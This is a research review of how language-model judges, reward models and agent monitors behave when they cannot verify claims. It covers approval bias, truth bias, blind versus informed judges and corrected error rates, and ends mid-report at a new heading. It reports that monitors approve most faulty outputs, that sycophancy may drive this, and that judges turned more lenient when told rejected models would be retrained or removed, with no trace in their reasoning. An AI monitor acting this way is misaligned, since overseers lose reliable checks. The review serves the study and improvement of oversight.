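# Do AI judges approve claims they cannot check?

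## What it means to approve a claim one cannot check

Companies and researchers now use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to check the work of other language models. One model writes an answer, a summary or a piece of code, and a second model decides whether it is acceptable. Often the second model lacks the facts it needs to judge the work. It may see a summary but not the article, or a claim that all tests passed but not the test results. Researchers disagree about how the second model behaves in these cases. Some find that it tends to approve the work, some find that it has no fixed tendency, and some expect the problem to fade as models and their tools improve. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because the same model can look careful on one batch of outputs and far too lenient on another.

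### Judges, reward models and monitors

A *judge* is a language model that reads an output and decides whether it is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, has a model review every change that its programmers propose to the company's code. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists other proposed uses, including grading student assignments, refereeing scientific papers and assessing job applications.

A *reward model* scores another model's outputs, and training pushes that other model to raise its scores. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to write better emails. The chatbot drafts several apologies to a customer, the reward model scores each draft, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody reads most of the drafts, so if the reward model scores a bad kind highly, the chatbot will produce more of it.

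A *monitor* reads the actions or messages of an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) and decides whether to allow or flag them. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a risky command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic classifier now makes that decision by default on most of the company's subscription plans. An *overseer* is any person or model in one of these roles.

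These jobs go to models mainly because there is too much output for people to check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that labeling the few thousand outputs in each dataset they used took experts a lot of work, while a deployed system can produce that many in seconds. Human reviewers also have limited attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, each of 1,053 paid testers met one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped it 143 times, while a classifier blocked the same commands 937 times. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in the session and about 5% after fifty prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and testers in a throwaway environment may take less care than they would with their own files, but one cannot assume that a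 human in place of an AI monitor would read carefully.

### Three ways of being unable to check

"The judge could not check the claim" can describe three quite different situations.

In one case, the evidence exists but the judge does not see it. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for the average cost of adding a storey to a home. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the answer alone three times, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer. They call a judge without the source material a *blind judge* and the same judge with it an *informed judge*. Making a blind judge more capable is of limited help. It may know the fact from its training, but it cannot tell from the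 answer alone whether the passages gave a cost.

A judge can also have all the evidence and lack the skill to use it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave models a student's program, the assignment and the test cases, and the models still approved faulty feedback.

These two problems can be hard to tell apart, partly because the outcome also depends on what the judge has to decide. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) reports a control experiment on 46 false answers that agents had written after reading misleadingly worded tool output. Changing the question from "is it supported?" to "is it correct?" did not reduce false approvals, and supplying the missing facts reduced them only partly. The judges rejected every answer only when both changes were made together. A judge may be right that a page supports a claim, while whoever reads the verdict takes it to mean that the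 claim is true.

In the remaining case, nobody knows the answer. *UQ* (2025) collects unsolved questions and uses models to screen proposed answers. The screening aims to rule out false answers, since it cannot prove true ones, and *UQ* warns that the screening models are often wrong when there are no known answers. It therefore had to compare screening methods on a different set of hard questions whose answers are known. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which covers open questions in biomedicine, gives each question a checklist, fixed before grading begins, of facts an answer must mention, uncertainties it must admit and things it must avoid, such as a definitive answer to an open question. The checklist raised agreement between judge models from a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.82, but judges can agree about a claim that none of them can check.

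### Two error rates

Researchers describe a judge by two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of valid outputs that it approves. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. Whatever is left of the invalid outputs, 1 − TNR, it wrongly approves. If g stands for the share of outputs that are valid, then

share approved = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

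The first term counts correct approvals and the second counts false ones.

A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, roughly what Jain and colleagues measured on feedback for student programs, can be right most of the time and still approve most invalid outputs. Given 1,000 outputs, of which 925 are valid, it would approve 888 of the valid outputs and about 56 of the 75 invalid ones, or three quarters. About 907 of its verdicts (91%) would be correct, compared with 925 if it had approved everything.

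If the same judge is given a different mix, with 500 valid and 500 invalid outputs, it approves 480 of the valid ones and 375 of the invalid ones, so about 44% of the outputs it approves are invalid.

| Valid outputs | Share approved | Verdicts that are right | Bad outputs among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 60.5% | 43.9% |
| 10% | 77.1% | 32.1% | 87.5% |

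An agent that attempts problems far beyond its ability might produce a mix like the one in the last row. From the top of the table to the bottom, the share of valid outputs falls from 92.5% to 10%, but the share approved falls only from 94% to 77%. Someone who watched only the approval rate would badly underestimate the decline in validity.

### Discrimination and leaning

Accuracy mixes how well a judge tells valid outputs from invalid ones (its *discrimination*) with how readily it approves in general (its *leaning*). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a related task, in which a model must decide whether a request calls for a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a measure that averages accuracy on requests that need the tool and accuracy on requests that don't. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called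 the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most requests, including many where it should not have.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two quantities. Let H be the approval rate for valid outputs and F the approval rate for invalid ones, so that H is the TPR and F is 1 − TNR. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

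Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.96) is about 1.75. How good the outputs look to the judge can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves, one for valid outputs and one for invalid outputs. The judge approves any output above some cutoff. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, and c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the cutoff is below the midpoint and the judge leans towards approval. For convenience, the formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread, which may not be true for a given judge.

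For the judge in the example, d′ = 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.1, and c = −½(1.75 + 0.67), or about −1.2. So the judge can partly tell valid outputs from invalid ones, but it leans strongly towards approval. A judge with the same d′ and no lean would approve about 70% of the valid outputs and 30% of the invalid ones.

The sign of c depends on which verdict counts as positive, and papers differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts rejection as positive, so a negative c there means readiness to reject. In this report, approval is always the positive verdict.

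A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of leniency. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a monitor at OpenAI that approves about 99% of the actions that agents submit to it. It also denies 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent oversteps its task. If nearly all the ordinary requests are harmless, those figures give a d′ of about 3.7 and a c of about −0.5. This monitor approves a larger share than the example judge and leans much less. (The two rates come from different sets of actions, and artificial cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so the numbers are only rough.)

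We also cannot tell from c why a judge leans. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question, asking for instance whether it was a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. For four of the sixteen models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The other twelve stayed cautious after Dong and colleagues removed that preference. A model's settings can also affect how it leans. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifted both discrimination and leaning.

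### The verdict when the input carries no information

Probability theory gives a precise meaning to evidence that does not help. In Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is valid after seeing some evidence are

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if valid) / P(evidence if invalid).

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose 92.5% of outputs are valid and a judge sees only that the text is fluent. If invalid outputs are just as fluent as valid ones, the judge should still put the chance of validity at 92.5%, because fluency tells it nothing about whether this particular output is valid.

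A judge that cannot check a claim must still return a verdict. A judge's *default* is the verdict it gives when the input carries no information. In signal detection terms, such a judge approves valid and invalid outputs at the same rate, so its sensitivity (d′) is zero and its verdicts reflect only its leaning toward approval or rejection.

Approving by default can be reasonable. For a judge with the example's d′, the line that gives the most correct verdicts is c = ln[(1 − g)/g] / d′, where g is the share of valid outputs. If 92.5% of outputs are valid, c is about −2.3, which means approving nearly everything. If half are valid, c is 0. The best line also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false approval does about twelve times the harm of a false rejection, the best line for the 92.5% mix returns to 0. A lean towards approval is harmful when it doesn't suit the outputs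 the judge receives or the consequences of approving them.

Missing evidence can also be informative. Suppose 90% of valid reports come with a test log, but only 30% of invalid ones do. An invalid report is then seven times as likely as a valid one to lack a log, so a missing log lowers the chance that a report is valid from 92.5% to about 64%. A judge that treats the missing log as neutral ignores this information. If no reports come with logs, however, a missing log doesn't change the chance that a report is valid.

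Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested how judges that compare two answers respond to an input without information. They showed the judge two copies of the same answer and allowed it to declare a tie. They call any preference between the copies "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor when no light falls on it. In their main test, two Qwen models picked a winner in none of 102 pairs. But a judge's default can depend on what form the lack of information takes. In an earlier test, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 blank pairs.

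### Forced choices and the option to be unsure

The Usami test works because the judges could declare a tie. Most judges must choose between two verdicts, so an approval given at 51% confidence looks the same as one given at 99%. A third verdict, such as "unsure", would distinguish them. As early as 1957, C. K. Chow, working on machines that read printed characters, showed that a classifier should decline to answer when no option is probable enough.

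A rater can be in doubt even when no fact is in question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider a rater who is asked whether a comment is toxic and finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable. If the rater must choose one, the rating doesn't show that the other also seemed reasonable. A "maybe" option, or permission to mark both answers, keeps that information. In their study of toxicity ratings, the judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for such cases.

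AI judges may pick a side even when they are allowed to answer that the evidence is conflicting or insufficient. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models that option when asking them to check claims against evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. On 150 claims that the dataset's annotators had labelled as conflicting, four separate judges chose a side in 21% to 48% of cases, although the prompt had defined the "conflicting" label and demonstrated it three times. Two of the judges, when asked in a separate question whether the evidence was two-sided, said it was in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. So the models could often recognise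 the conflict but did not report it. Their error was picking a side, which could mean rejecting the claim as well as approving it.

Abstentions can be misleading. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions, varied the wording and layout of the options, and found that some of the abstentions came from the prompt. A judge may also answer "unsure" when it could have picked the better answer. When Usami and colleagues switched to a stricter prompt, one Qwen model picked the better of two different answers 59% of the time, down from 82%.

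Some recent systems have explicit rules for handling doubt. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) prompts the judge not to treat an agent's claims as proof and to answer "unknown" when evidence is missing or ambiguous. Its software then overrides any firm verdict that lacks a valid citation. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ranks verdicts, from lowest to highest, as refuted, unverified, partial and verified, and an intermediate claim can rank no higher than the weakest claim it depends on. Such rules only help if the verdicts are used accordingly. If a company lets every "unknown" through, it is again forcing a choice between approval and rejection, with approval as the default.

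### Correcting the approval rate

Many evaluations treat the share of outputs that a judge approved as the share that are valid. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this figure can be too high or too low. Their example judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. If 50% of outputs are valid, it approves 60%, which is too high. If 90% are valid, it approves 84%, which is too low. The two kinds of error cancel when 75% are valid. In general, they cancel when the valid share is (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR). For the judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, that share is about 95%, so its approval rate overstates quality in nearly every realistic case.

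The remedy is to solve the share-approved formula for g:

estimated share valid = (share approved + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

When the example judge approves 94.4% of outputs, the formula gives 0.194 / 0.21, or about 92.5%, which is the true figure. To estimate the judge's two rates used in the formula, people must label a sample of outputs as valid or invalid and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the labelled sample and the test set. When their illustrative judge approves 30% of outputs, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points.

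When the judge is poor, the correction magnifies small errors. The divisor for the example judge is only 0.21, so an error of one point in the share approved becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that the correction reduced the bias for all six models they evaluated, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. None of the judges they tried there was good enough to beat the simpler method of using the same human labels to answer the question directly, although one judge was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

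The method allows the share of valid outputs to differ between the labelled sample and the test, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if, for instance, a newer model makes subtler mistakes than the one whose outputs people labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that lets the rates differ between groups of outputs. Both versions correct an average and cannot identify which approved outputs are bad. They also require somebody who knows the right answers. If the judge lacked the source, a person can read it, and if the judge lacked skill, an expert can often supply the label. Nobody can label a sample of questions that nobody can answer, so the judge's error rates on such questions remain unknown.

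## The view that AI judges approve by default

Some researchers conclude from their tests that AI judges recognise good work but rarely reject bad work. On this view, a judge approves an output unless it finds a definite fault, even if it has doubts that it cannot settle. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a web page about the study of feedback on student programs, describes the judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". Supporters can also point to judges that accept failed runs by computer-use agents, and to reward models that favour confident text.

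An early report of leniency came from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), in which eleven language models marked other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges had the reference answers and replied only "correct" or "incorrect". Weaker judges approved about as many right answers as stronger ones did, but rejected far fewer wrong answers. The best judges rejected right answers more often than they approved wrong ones. So in 2024 leniency looked like a weakness of poor judges on an easy task.

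### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

Jain and colleagues found leniency in much stronger models. They used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected each program and wrote comments to help the student. The models then judged all the comments, including their own. Human experts also labelled every comment written by six of the models. A comment was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code the student had not written. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 were invalid, or roughly 7.5%.

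Most of the fourteen judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The judges unanimously approved 58% of the valid comments but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all fourteen. If each judge had independently missed three quarters of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have been missed by all fourteen. The judges therefore tended to miss the same faults, unless the experts had mislabelled some of the comments.

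Headline scores also overstate how well judges tell good answers from bad on other tasks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026. When they corrected for chance agreement, the judges' agreement scores fell by 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots.

In the student-program study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less inclined to approve comments than the other judges, but no better than a typical judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. Its d′ was about 1.1, the same as a typical judge's, while its c was about −0.45, compared with a typical −1.2.

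Strict judges also made large errors. The experts found that 92.8% of the comments by one model, Qwen Coder Plus, were valid. The judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the strictest judge was much further from the experts' figure than the most lenient one.

### Majority votes, vetoes and calibration

Jain and colleagues tried three ways to estimate more accurately how many comments were valid. They measured each by its largest error on any of the six labelled models. For single judges, that error was 17.6 percentage points.

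A majority vote of the fourteen judges reduced the error only to 14.8 points. Part of the remaining error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or unusable, often because a judge had misquoted the comment or given the wrong line number. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

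A *minority veto* worked better. Under this rule, a comment fails if at least four of the fourteen judges reject it. The rule reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and passed 95.5% of the valid comments, but it rejected only 30.9% of the invalid ones.

The estimate was good because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Out of 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly approve about 52. It would approve 935 in total, only ten too many. If half the comments were valid, it would approve about 82% of all comments. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to choose the number four, which suits this particular dataset.

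Their most accurate method used regression to estimate each judge's leniency, applying the share-approved formula to every pairing of a model with a judge. With fourteen models in each role, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns: a valid share for each model and two rates for each judge. The observed shares alone cannot determine the unknowns, because lenient judges reading poor comments can produce the same approval rates as accurate judges reading good ones. Human labels for some of the models help distinguish these cases. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made the method as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the error on the remaining model to 1.2 points.

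Like simpler corrections, this one assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, and a teacher cannot use it to tell which comments are bad.

### Failing to check and being unable to check

The main objection to using this study as evidence for approval by default is that the judges could have checked the comments. They had the assignment, the student's program, the test results and a corrected version of the program. The prompt warned them that the comments might be invalid and told them to identify the student's mistakes before ruling. A judge that cannot verify a claim might behave differently, for instance by refusing to approve it because the evidence is missing.

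The small share of invalid comments also makes the result harder to interpret. With 92.5% of comments valid, approving nearly everything gives the fewest errors, so by that standard the judges were too strict. But the prompts did not state this share, and each covered only one program, so the judges could not have inferred it from other cases. Their leniency must have come from the models themselves or from the prompt. In the prompt's one worked example, the ideal judge rated a comment "valid". Jain and colleagues did not test whether an example of a rejection would have made the judges stricter.

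Lie detection comes close to testing what judges do when they cannot check a claim. Someone who reads a hotel review, for example, usually can't find out whether the writer stayed at the hotel, and has to go by how the review sounds.

### Truth-default theory

According to the truth-default theory of Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Until then, the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of psychology experiments in which an assistant pretends to be another participant. Researchers often do this, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

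Asking people whether someone is lying stops them from believing automatically, but they still call more statements true than false, a tendency known as *truth bias*. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises Bond and DePaulo's review of more than 200 studies, in which people judged about 57% of statements to be true. They were right about 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%. Warnings about deception help people catch more lies but also make them doubt more true statements, and Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel. In signal detection terms, a warning moves the cutoff and leaves d′ about the same.

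Levine at first attributed truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers it useful, because most people are honest most of the time and communication depends on trust. The same argument could justify a lenient AI judge only where most outputs are good.

An AI judge is always asked to assess something, so its closest human counterpart is a person whom a researcher has asked whether someone is lying. The truth default is more relevant to a model that reads a colleague's report while doing other work and hasn't been asked to assess it.

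### Lie-detection tests on language models

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. Depending on the prompt, people judged 59% to 64% of the statements true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 also failed to suspect deception when not asked about it.

The models' answers depended heavily on the prompt. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) gives the earlier results for each prompt. The models caught about 1% of the lies when the question was neutral and 4.5% when the prompt mentioned that a text might be deceptive. When the prompt stated that half the texts were deceptive, they caught 45%, but their accuracy on true statements fell from nearly 100% to 78%.

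Barkett and colleagues then ran a similar test on eight newer models, using the same three kinds of prompt and 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Six of the models formed three pairs, each from a single company, with one model trained to reason step by step before answering and one not. The table shows the share of reviews that each of these six judged truthful, which would be near 50% for an unbiased judge.

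| Model | Neutral question | Deception mentioned | Told that half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

GPT-4.1 fits the view well. Across the three prompts, it was right about 98% of the genuine reviews but only 16% of the fakes. But o3 showed almost no bias toward either answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called most of the reviews fake once the prompt mentioned deception. On average, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews genuine and the others 71%. Barkett and colleagues consider both figures higher than the human rate, although 59% is close to the human rate in the studies above.

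These judges were all reading hotel reviews, and the lean can reverse in other settings. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports on 12 experiments in which Markowitz and Levine showed an AI model recordings of people and asked whether they were lying. In one study, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so it called most people liars. The same research found a truth bias when people talked about their friends.

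Instructions can also change how often models judge statements to be true. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models the core principles of one of seven theories of lying and asked them to judge 700 statements from interviews, trials and reviews. In half the runs, the models also received passages from the research behind the theory. Models judged 88.1% of the statements to be true when the prompt contained truth-default theory, and 32.2% when it contained a theory that liars avoid checkable details. Overall, the models were right about 61% of the true statements and 45% of the lies, almost the same as people in the Bond and DePaulo review.

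None of the theories made the models good lie detectors. Since 416 of the 700 statements were true, a judge that called every statement true would have scored 59.4%, while accuracy under the best theory was 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for what to answer when the text contained few clues. Every run included some theory, however, so we can't know from this experiment whether the same models would have leaned toward answering true or false without one.

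These studies support a weaker claim than approval by default. Many models tend to judge people truthful when there is little evidence and the question is neutral, but a sentence in the prompt or a change of setting can remove or reverse that tendency. The tests also concern people who may be lying, and a judge may treat a chatbot's honest mistakes differently.

### Judges that know what a rejection will lead to

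Some evidence suggests that judges become more lenient when the prompt mentions consequences for the model under review. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label answers as safe or unsafe, then to label the same answers again with an extra passage in the prompt. The passage had three versions, which said that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently removed from service, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

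The largest effects came from borderline answers, which the researchers had produced by having a model write subtly harmful replies. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judges approved these shares of the borderline answers:

| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 66.9% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 76.7% |
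| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.3% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 68.7% |

The judges were also more lenient when their approval would put a model in front of millions of people (last column), so concern for the model under review can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected them to be stricter in that case.

A keyword search of 4,560 verdicts from DeepSeek-R1-32B found no mention of the consequences in its written reasoning. Someone checking that reasoning for bias would have found no sign of it.

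The effect is less consistent than these figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested three judges on four types of answer with three consequences. Approvals rose in 30 of the 36 comparisons on HarmBench. On WildGuard, another set of safety tests, they rose in 16 of 36, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 7. On MT-Bench, which uses ordinary questions, all three judges became stricter towards answers that refused to help. DeepSeek-R1-32B also ran with some randomness, so a few of its verdicts would probably have changed on a second run anyway. Even with no mention of consequences, the judges approved more than 60% of the borderline answers on HarmBench, and mentioning consequences added at most ten points.

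### Why a judge might lean towards approval

One proposed cause is that companies train models to please people. If human raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on those ratings can teach a model to agree. Gupta and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results, and Barkett and colleagues describe the pattern in GPT-4.1 as sycophancy. But the writer of a hotel review is not the model's user, and the user in those tests expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias, a general readiness to believe, from sycophancy, which is agreement that training has rewarded. Markowitz and Hancock proposed that truth bias comes instead from the enormous amount of human writing that models first learn from. None of these studies used the same model as a judge before and after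 training on human ratings, which could test these explanations.

Leniency may also come from an expectation that most outputs are fine. The prompts that gave the true share of lies at least partly tested this. If a false expectation were the only problem, a judge told that half the reviews were fake should have called about half of them truthful. Claude 3.5 Haiku did roughly that. GPT-4.1 still called 85% of the reviews truthful, and o3, which had little bias to begin with, hardly changed its answers. So expectations seem to explain much of the leniency in some models but little in others.

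Finally, finding a fault takes more work than approving, because a rejection usually needs a reason. Barkett and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning reduces truth bias because it makes a model examine a statement before it answers. In their tests, the reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less truth-biased than the models they were paired with, but DeepSeek's was more truth-biased. The paired models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. In the student-program study, the judges had to write an analysis before each verdict and were still lenient.

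Judges may also be more lenient when they have more to check. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared verdicts on whether a model had broken a rule, with the rule shown either alone or among the full set. Judges were more lenient when they saw the full set, even for some of the most important rules in OpenAI's guidelines for its models, such as staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. The judges may have examined each rule less closely, or they may have found an excuse for the violation in another rule, which is the researchers' interpretation.

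A simple model shows how the difficulty of finding faults could produce leniency without any wish to please. Suppose a judge finds a real fault with probability p, imagines a fault with probability q, and approves whenever it has found nothing. Then

TPR = 1 − q

TNR = p + (1 − p) × q.

With p = 0.22 and q = 0.04, the judge approves 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones, much like the typical judge of student feedback. If the judge has nothing to check the output against, p may fall to zero, and it will then approve 96% of all outputs, valid or invalid. GPT-4.1 came close to this with the hotel reviews, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected most of them when the prompt raised the possibility of deception.

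## The view that a judge without evidence has no fixed leaning

In the simple model of fault-finding, a judge without evidence approves nearly everything only because it rarely reports made-up faults. If it reported them in 80% of outputs, it would approve only 20% of valid outputs and 20% of invalid ones.

This suggests an alternative to the view that judges approve by default. Without evidence, a judge can't tell true claims from false ones. Whether it errs toward approving or rejecting them depends on the question in the prompt, any example verdicts included with it, and the judge's priors about the subject.

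### Why no judge can recover what its input lacks

In the home-extension example, the assistant's reply was wrong because one of its passages gave a price range. If none of the passages had given a cost, the same reply would have been right. A judge that reads only the reply receives the same words in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

Suppose it approves such replies with probability a. It is then right in a share a of the valid cases and in a share 1 − a of the invalid ones. The average of the two shares, which researchers call *balanced accuracy*, is

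[a + (1 − a)] / 2 = 1/2.

A judge that approves everything scores 50%, and so does one that rejects everything or tosses a coin. Since every approval rate a gives the same score, something other than the evidence must determine a judge's rate.

Information theory has a general version of this argument, the *data-processing inequality*. Let T be whether the output is valid, X everything the judge has to go on, and V its verdict. The verdict can depend on T only through X, so

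I(T; V) ≤ I(T; X),

where I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. If X reveals nothing about validity, the verdict can't either, however capable the judge is or however long it reasons.

X includes what the judge learned in training and any clues in the writing style, so most blind judges do a little better than chance. The inequality also limits only the best possible judge, and a real one may do worse when given more to read. Kumar and colleagues, who use the argument to explain their experiments, tried to derive numerical predictions from the same body of theory. Of the 81 predictions they wrote down in advance and then tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set.

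### One judge, with and without the source

In those experiments, Kumar and colleagues changed only whether the judge saw the source material. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test used 632 sentences from news summaries, and human annotators had marked about half of the sentences as wrong. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Seeing the article therefore led the judge to reject far fewer correct sentences, but did not help it find more errors.

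The blind judge thus approved 20% of the correct sentences and 7% of the wrong ones. That gives

d′ = −0.84 + 1.48 ≈ 0.6

c = −½(−0.84 − 1.48) ≈ +1.2.

When the judge had the article, d′ rose to about 1.5 and c fell to about +0.3. Without the article, the judge leaned towards rejection about as strongly as the typical judge of student feedback leaned towards approval.

The same calculation gives quite different leanings on two other tasks. In one, the judge ruled on 1,100 claims, half of which a document supported. In the other, it ruled on 1,000 answers to factual questions, half of them false. (Some of the rates for invalid outputs below follow from the published balanced accuracies.)

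| Task | What the judge saw | Valid approved | Invalid approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Summary | 20% | 7% | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| News summaries | Summary and article | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Claims | Claim | 57% | 42% | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claims | Claim and document | 85% | 26% | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Factual questions | Answer | 80% | 22% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Factual questions | Answer and question | 46% | 17% | 0.9 | +0.5 |
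| Factual questions | Answer, question and source | 85% | 15% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

On the claims, the blind judge could barely tell the supported from the unsupported, and it had no lean at all.

The strong lean on news summaries is partly a product of the method. The prompt listed types of defect for the judge to look for. Kumar and colleagues also ran the judge three times on each summary and counted a sentence as flagged if any run reported a defect in it. If the runs had been independent, a single run would have flagged about 42% of the correct sentences and 59% of the wrong ones, which gives a c of almost exactly zero. Three runs of one model on one text are surely not independent, so the true figure for a single run lies between no lean and the strong lean in the table.

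Pooling can't explain the difference the article made, though, because both conditions used it. Under the same assumption of independence, the informed judge's c would be about −0.6, well below the blind judge's. For the claims and the factual questions, the researchers took a majority of the three votes, so counting every complaint didn't produce the +0.5 lean in the table.

The judge could also err in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. When they replaced the instruction with a list of the kinds of requirement it might contain, the judge caught 37.5% of the violations, compared with 77.9% when it saw the instruction. A reply that breaks a word limit looks normal to a reader who doesn't know about the limit, whereas a sentence about a news event makes a claim that the reader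 can doubt.

If the data-processing argument is right, the source should help most with errors that leave no trace in the output. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues rated 49 kinds of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the text under review. Seeing the source raised the share of errors the judge found by 21 points on average when all the evidence lay outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence was in the text. Across the 49 kinds, the rank correlation between the rating and the source's effect was 0.65. It falls to 0.58 without the English-to-German and English-to-Russian translation tasks, where the share of errors found was 7 to 11 points lower when the judge could see the English original.

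A judge may also fail to use a source it has been given. Giving the judge the supporting knowledge raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents.

### Cheap and costly judges

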